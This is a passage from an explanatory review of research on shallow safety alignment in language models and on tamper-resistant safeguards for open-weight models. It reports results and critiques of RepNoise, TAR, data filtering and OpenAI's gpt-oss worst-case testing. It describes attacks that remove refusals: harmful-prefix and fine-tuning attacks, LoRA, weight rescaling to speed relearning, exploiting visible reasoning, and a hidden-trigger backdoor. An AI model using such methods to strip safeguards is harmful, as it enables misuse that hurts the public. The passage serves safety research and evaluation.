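Let Δ be the log probability that the original model gives a training token, minus the log probability that the model being fine-tuned gives it. The two models start out identical, so Δ starts at 0. As fine-tuning makes the token more likely, Δ becomes negative. The method multiplies each token's ordinary correction by 2σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β sets how strict the limit is at that position.

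At Δ = 0 the weight is 1, so training begins normally. At Δ = −2 the token has become about 7.4 times as likely as it was in the original model, and the weight depends on β. For the first token the team used β = 0.5, which gives a weight of 2σ(−1), or about 0.54. For the second to fifth tokens they used β = 2, which gives 2σ(−4), or about 0.04, so learning at those positions has almost stopped. From the sixth token on they used β = 0.1, which gives 2σ(−0.2), or about 0.90, so learning continues almost as usual.

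After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. On the obedient-identity data from 2023, the rate was 8.1% with the constraint and 79.5% without it. The hidden-trigger attack, which had evaded safety audits, succeeded 10.9% of the time with the constraint and 90.9% without it. These results are stronger evidence for the shallow account than the KL measurements are, because the team changed how far fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of the early tokens, and safety changed as a result.

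The constraint's effect on performance varied with the task. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Gemma did at least as well on GSM8k with the constraint as without it, and both models came within two points of ordinary fine-tuning at summarising dialogue and writing database queries. Like the safety examples from 2023, the constraint works only when the company runs the training.

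Mittal told O'Regan that the aim was to teach models "a notion of safety that goes beyond the first few tokens". He considers deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient, and said that "More work must be done to build upon it." Henderson called the trade-off between safety and usefulness "a careful balancing act". The paper does not attribute every vulnerability to shallow alignment, and it warns that attackers may adapt to both remedies.

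### Whether more depth is enough

Later tests support that caution. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models far longer harmful openings, up to thousands of tokens. After 500 tokens, a Gemma-2 model with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. Some decline is unsurprising, because Qi and colleagues had trained on openings of no more than 100 tokens. But an attacker can choose the length, and Zhang and colleagues argue that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening.

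Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the effect of recovery training. After 50 updates on Alpaca, the Gemma-2 model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy doesn't change the model's weights. Chat software places special tokens before each of the model's replies to mark where the reply begins. Inserting those tokens again partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, apparently because its safety training taught it to refuse just after them. In a second version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at the inserted tokens and stops the reply if that state indicates harm, so the model doesn't have to write a refusal.

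The classifier stopped at least 99.7% of harmful replies after 500-token openings on Gemma-2, and wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of harmless replies on any of eight test sets. It still caught about 90% of harmful replies after the team had fine-tuned the model on harmful data. This complicates the idea that safety exists only at the start of a reply, because the model's internal state still differs between harmful and harmless text long after the model has stopped refusing. But the four jailbreak methods in the tests all predate the classifier, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who sets out to fool it. The check also depends on the operator controlling the software, because anyone running the model privately could switch it off.

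Lyu and colleagues object to depth as the goal for a different reason. They began with a proper refusal, inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point and let the model continue. The reply could turn harmful even after a long refusal, so a model that refuses for its first hundred tokens may still be vulnerable at the next one. Their remedy is to try several insertions for each training example, pick the one most likely to make the current model continue harmfully, and train the model to return to its refusal. This made models more robust to inserted phrases, and their results against harmful openings and common jailbreaks remained competitive with those of other methods.

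Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, reach much the same conclusion. They treat shallow alignment as a special case of a weakness that can appear at any point in a reply. They also found that how closely a model's internal state matches known patterns of refusal does not predict whether it will withstand an inserted phrase. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' classifier, since a model can contain information about harm that does not control what it writes. Park and Kim simulate interruptions partway through replies and train on the results, and the protection extends to attacks on the opening. In practice, both this method and Lyu and colleagues' extend recovery training to more situations, so the disagreement with Qi and colleagues is mainly over what the model must learn to recover from.

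### Unfinished training or a weak safety signal

Other researchers disagree more about the cause. In a 2026 conference paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues contend that safety training begins to change later tokens but doesn't finish, because the training signal weakens further into the reply. Young's proof implies that the usual objective could never finish changing them, whereas Bach and colleagues treat the later positions as undertrained and try to complete their training.

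The team looked for "base-favoured" tokens, which have a higher probability in the base model than in the aligned model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Finding such tokens proves little by itself, because probabilities must add up to 1, so any two models that differ will each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The analysis also paired a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version. The team got better evidence by penalising these tokens as Llama-3.1 generated its replies, which cut the success rate of a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%.

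Building the penalty into training gave uneven results. Against longer openings, attack success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1 but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5. On Llama-2, where the team also tested recovery training, attack success was almost the same for the two methods, at 0.5% and 0.8%. Both also left the model equally safe after fine-tuning on Dolly. Different tests may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a collapse after fine-tuning on Alpaca. They supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, while Bach and colleagues' fine-tuning test used ordinary harmful requests. Fine-tuning may leave a model able to refuse at the start of a reply but unable to recover once a harmful answer has begun.

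Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, blame superficial safety alignment on competition between goals. Models learn to judge whether a request is safe only as a by-product of learning to write replies that people prefer, so training on tone and style weakens the safety signal. Li and Kim doubt that recovery examples fix this, because a model trained to return to safety once may fail when harmful content keeps reappearing.

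Li and Kim add a special token used only to classify the request and the text so far as safe or harmful. The model repeats the check as it writes, and repeated warnings trigger a refusal. With a five-token harmful opening, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for recovery training. But Li and Kim took the 2.8% from Qi and colleagues' paper, while their own test started from a Llama-2 base model and used different training data, so the small gap can't show that a diluted signal is the true cause. The result on a Mistral chat model is stronger. The method cut the success rate of harmful openings from 92.12% to 0.4%, with only a small loss on a general test. The repeated checks added less than 20% to the number of tokens processed.

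The method builds on Li and Kim's earlier hypothesis that safety training teaches a model to make a yes-or-no decision at the start of a reply. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, they also reported in that work that freezing certain safety-critical neurons preserves safety during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues had found that freezing weights gave little protection, so the benefit probably depends on which parts a developer freezes and what data the model is then fine-tuned on.

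In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the training method as well as the safety data, so a single account of shallow alignment may not fit every model equally well.

### Reasoning before the reply

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them many more tokens in which to detect a harmful request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they reasoned for longer, even without special training against those attacks. The attacks' success rate approached zero in many cases, though there were important exceptions.

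Mittal and his colleagues examined an assumption behind that result, that the attacker cannot see the model's reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first confirmed that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust when the reasoning is hidden. When the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust.

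In a simplified calculation, if each token of reasoning had a 0.01% chance of starting a harmful disclosure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 10,000. A refusal at the start of the final answer would come too late, because the attacker would already have read the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution because, as Wu and colleagues point out, attackers may be able to extract it or exploit models that use tools while they reason.

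Longer reasoning also seems to help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2026) reports that one model for images and text gained little from extra reasoning until researchers made its image-processing component more robust. Bach and colleagues saw something similar when they tested Qwen-3, a reasoning model, on 384 harmful openings. Before their additional safety training, the model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 replies, but only nine of those were safe. Afterwards, it reasoned about safety in 231 replies, and 196 of those were safe.

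## Whether safeguards on open-weight models can last

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Mittal and 24 co-authors distinguish two goals that discussions of AI often confuse. Safety means preventing harm, usually accidental, that a system does to the world around it. Security means protecting the system from attackers. A failure of one can cause a failure of the other. For example, if an attacker breaks a chatbot's guardrail, security has failed, and any harm the chatbot then does is a safety failure.

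Preventing accidents and preventing attacks need different measurements. Accidents tend to happen at a steady rate, which a developer can estimate from past use. If a model fails on one request in a million and receives ten million requests a day, it will fail about ten times a day. But an attacker who finds a request that triggers the failure can send it repeatedly, with a failure rate of 100%. Safety training minimises the average loss over a fixed collection of requests, whereas security requires minimising the largest loss that any attacker could cause.

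A safeguard that attackers can defeat may still prevent many accidents, and Qi and colleagues warn against dismissing it. They more often see the opposite problem, developers' reports that neglect attacks. Meta's paper on Llama 2 uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about attacks on the model.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. They compare them to problems in sending a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but someone who alters the message on purpose can recalculate it. Detecting deliberate changes takes a code that depends on a secret key.

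This boundary is simpler, but it puts the same weakness in two categories. When fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, that is a safety problem if the customer meant well and a security problem if not. The comparison with messages also suggests why open-weight models are so hard to defend. The attacker has everything the developer builds into the weights, so there is no equivalent of a secret key.

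### Whether jailbroken answers do any harm

Critics of jailbreak research object that jailbroken models' answers are too poor to matter. A model may explain how to build a bomb, but the explanation is naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues largely accept this about the models of 2024, but argue that guardrails are worth protecting in their own right, because researchers who learn to protect them now will be better prepared when models can do more damage.

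Later tests support part of the objection. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. When they chose the most harmful result regardless of side effects, some models lost most of their ability. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model readily agrees to harmful requests, but its answers are probably of little use.

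But an attacker doesn't have to accept that loss. Hossain and colleagues also looked for attacks that lowered a model's score on the general test by no more than a tenth of its original value. For each of the 21 models, at least one such attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

OpenAI reached a similar result with gpt-oss, its own open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general capabilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it did slightly better than the company's closed model o3 on one and worse on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

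A well-made jailbroken model is therefore about as capable as the original, and in 2025 the models' limited ability kept the danger down. That ability has been growing. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution, and Hossain and colleagues put the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. This favours the reply in the position paper. But neither study measured whether people with access to a tampered model could do more harm than people without it, so the size of the danger remains uncertain.

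### What RepNoise and TAR promised

A safeguard is durable if changing the model's weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is much harder than usual. Ordinary refusal training is not durable, and protecting the first few tokens during fine-tuning does not help once the weights are public. Two methods from 2024 were meant to be more durable.

RepNoise, from Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, with the aim of leaving an attacker nothing useful to recover. Its developers reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions. They acknowledged that aggressive enough fine-tuning could break the defence.

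TAR is the work of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. They then simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measure how much it has recovered, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In their main experiments they repeated this 750 times. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimise

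a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks. T is low when the attacked model is still uncertain about the dangerous material, and R is low when the original model keeps its ordinary abilities. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two.

When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training for uncertainty instead blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

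They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after fine-tuning attacks. With four other methods, the average after attacks was between 61.3% and 66.0%. An early version of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but a later version reduced the claim to 26 attacks and hundreds of steps.

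### Five ways to overrate a defence

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested both methods on the models that their developers had released. Mittal and Henderson are the senior authors, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The team compares a claim of durability to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools, but a buyer knows what it does cover. The team therefore attacked each defence almost entirely within the limits that its developers had set.

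The first pitfall was overlooking random variation between runs. RepNoise's developers had fed the attack data to the model in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds tested, the most successful attack run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to about 45%. For each of the three attacks, the most successful of five runs raised accuracy above 60%.

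The original figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported them accurately. But an attacker can keep the best run and discard the rest. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

The second pitfall was the software used to run the attacks. Both teams of developers had written their own training programs. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used public one, the attacks on RepNoise worked more consistently and made the defended model as vulnerable as the original. The attacks on TAR also became more reliable.

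Third, small changes to the attack made a large difference. One adjustment to the training schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. TAR was also weak against LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this weakness but had not stressed it in their security claims.

The fourth pitfall was the format of the questions. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on biosecurity when its answer was taken to be the letter with the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had either GPT-4o or a person read its written answers. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. TAR's developers then released a second version without this weakness.

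The fifth was side effects. The second version often gave nonsense answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it did badly on tests the original evaluation had left out.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
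| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last two rows show that a defence against one kind of misuse weakened the model's refusals in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model forget some of its earlier safety training.

TAR also looked stronger because its developers reported an average over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset and only two used LoRA. A defence that stopped the other 26 would have a 93% success rate but fail against anyone who used LoRA. The position paper describes this difference between average and worst case.

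Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on material it was supposed to retain largely restored its biosecurity accuracy, and fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Training on data that doesn't contain the knowledge could not have brought it back if it were gone. TAR's resistance to some attacks apparently came from very large, damaging changes to the weights in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and an attacker can prevent those changes. They resemble the early disruption that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid when designing TAR.

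RepNoise's claim therefore fails even against the attacks its developers had in mind. TAR's broad claim fails too, though Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes some attacks harder, and they credit both teams with early progress. They do not claim that every durable safeguard will fail, and two case studies could not show that.

### Later tests of TAR and its rivals

Tamirisa and colleagues have a reasonable answer to some of this. Their threat model is an attacker with limited computing power, since anyone who could afford most of the cost of training a model could build one without safeguards. They present TAR as evidence that progress is possible, and measure progress by the number and strength of the attacks a defence survives. In a later version, they admit that resistance to methods such as LoRA varies, argue that developers can patch specific weaknesses, and thank Qi,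 Wei, Mittal and Henderson for useful discussions.

Independent results have been less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR-defended model that TAR's developers had released. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on the general test before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. They also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness.

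Some defences did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for the purpose, cut the harmfulness score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 on every model. Resistance to only the weaker attack is roughly what a rating like TL-15 would mean for a language model, and it might be worth having against accidental damage.

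In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measure models every 100 steps during an attack, because a defence that lasts 400 steps is better than one that lasts 50, even if both eventually fail. At each point they multiply safety, the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, by capability, its average accuracy on general tests. TAR came last of 11 models. It scored 0.917 for safety over the whole attack but only 0.144 for capability, so it got the dangerous questions wrong largely because it got most questions wrong. It is hard to judge the other defences from the ranking, because an undefended model came first and the best defended Llama model scored 0.321 against 0.316 for a slightly newer undefended one, on tests of only 100 questions each.

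All these tests concern changes to the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remain brittle when someone tampers with a model without training it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The best case for durable safeguards comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents. In the strictest version, they deleted every document with at least two of the keywords, or 8.42% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the suspect documents and restored the harmless ones. The full filtering process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

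The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on subjects other than biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences the team tested. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left their knowledge of biological threats unchanged, so they passed the test that RepNoise and TAR had failed.

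A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached. The team notes that someone who could find such a document could also read it without the model's help.

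Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, has since challenged the claim that filtering makes a model slow to relearn. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out that the same model can be easy or hard to fine-tune depending on how its weights are scaled. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights, a and b. The product is 1 both when a = b = 1 and when a = 4 and b = 1/4, so the model behaves identically. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the second model learns about eight times as fast.

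Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and trained them on biosecurity questions for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on those questions without rescaling and 69.3% with it, while the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering after accounting for scaling.

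That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. On questions kept out of the training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered model 60.0%, so part of the gap may remain. The test used three runs per setting and 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained for up to 10,000 steps on scientific text. The result does establish that a model's lack of knowledge cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical example of a model that holds no information about a task yet learns it in a single step.

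The main result of *Deep Ignorance* meets the durability paper's standard for the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which included full fine-tuning and LoRA. But they ran only four long attacks, all at the same training speed, and reported averages rather than the worst case. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds after 10,000 steps of training by an attacker who rescales the weights first. *DETER* (2026) continues this approach by repeatedly suppressing dangerous knowledge during the original training to make it harder to add later. It cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering individual tokens works better as models grow.

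### Testing as if the safeguard will fail

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and measured what that person would gain, instead of testing whether the refusals would last. Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods and gave the model a web browser for the biology tests.

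In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the resulting model scored about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above the rival open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models already available. The other open-weight models had not been through the same malicious training, so their worst-case capability was probably higher than measured, which would make the added risk even smaller.

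OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. This had no clear effect, as the model's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Removing half the data on a subject evidently does much less than removing nearly all of it, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

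OpenAI's claim meets most of the durability paper's standard, because OpenAI specified the attacker and tested an attack built for the model, and the claim does not depend on the safeguard holding. But OpenAI tested its own product, with methods that outsiders cannot fully check. The conclusion also depends on the other models and the best training methods available in 2025. Attackers can later apply better methods to the same weights, and OpenAI cannot recall copies already downloaded.
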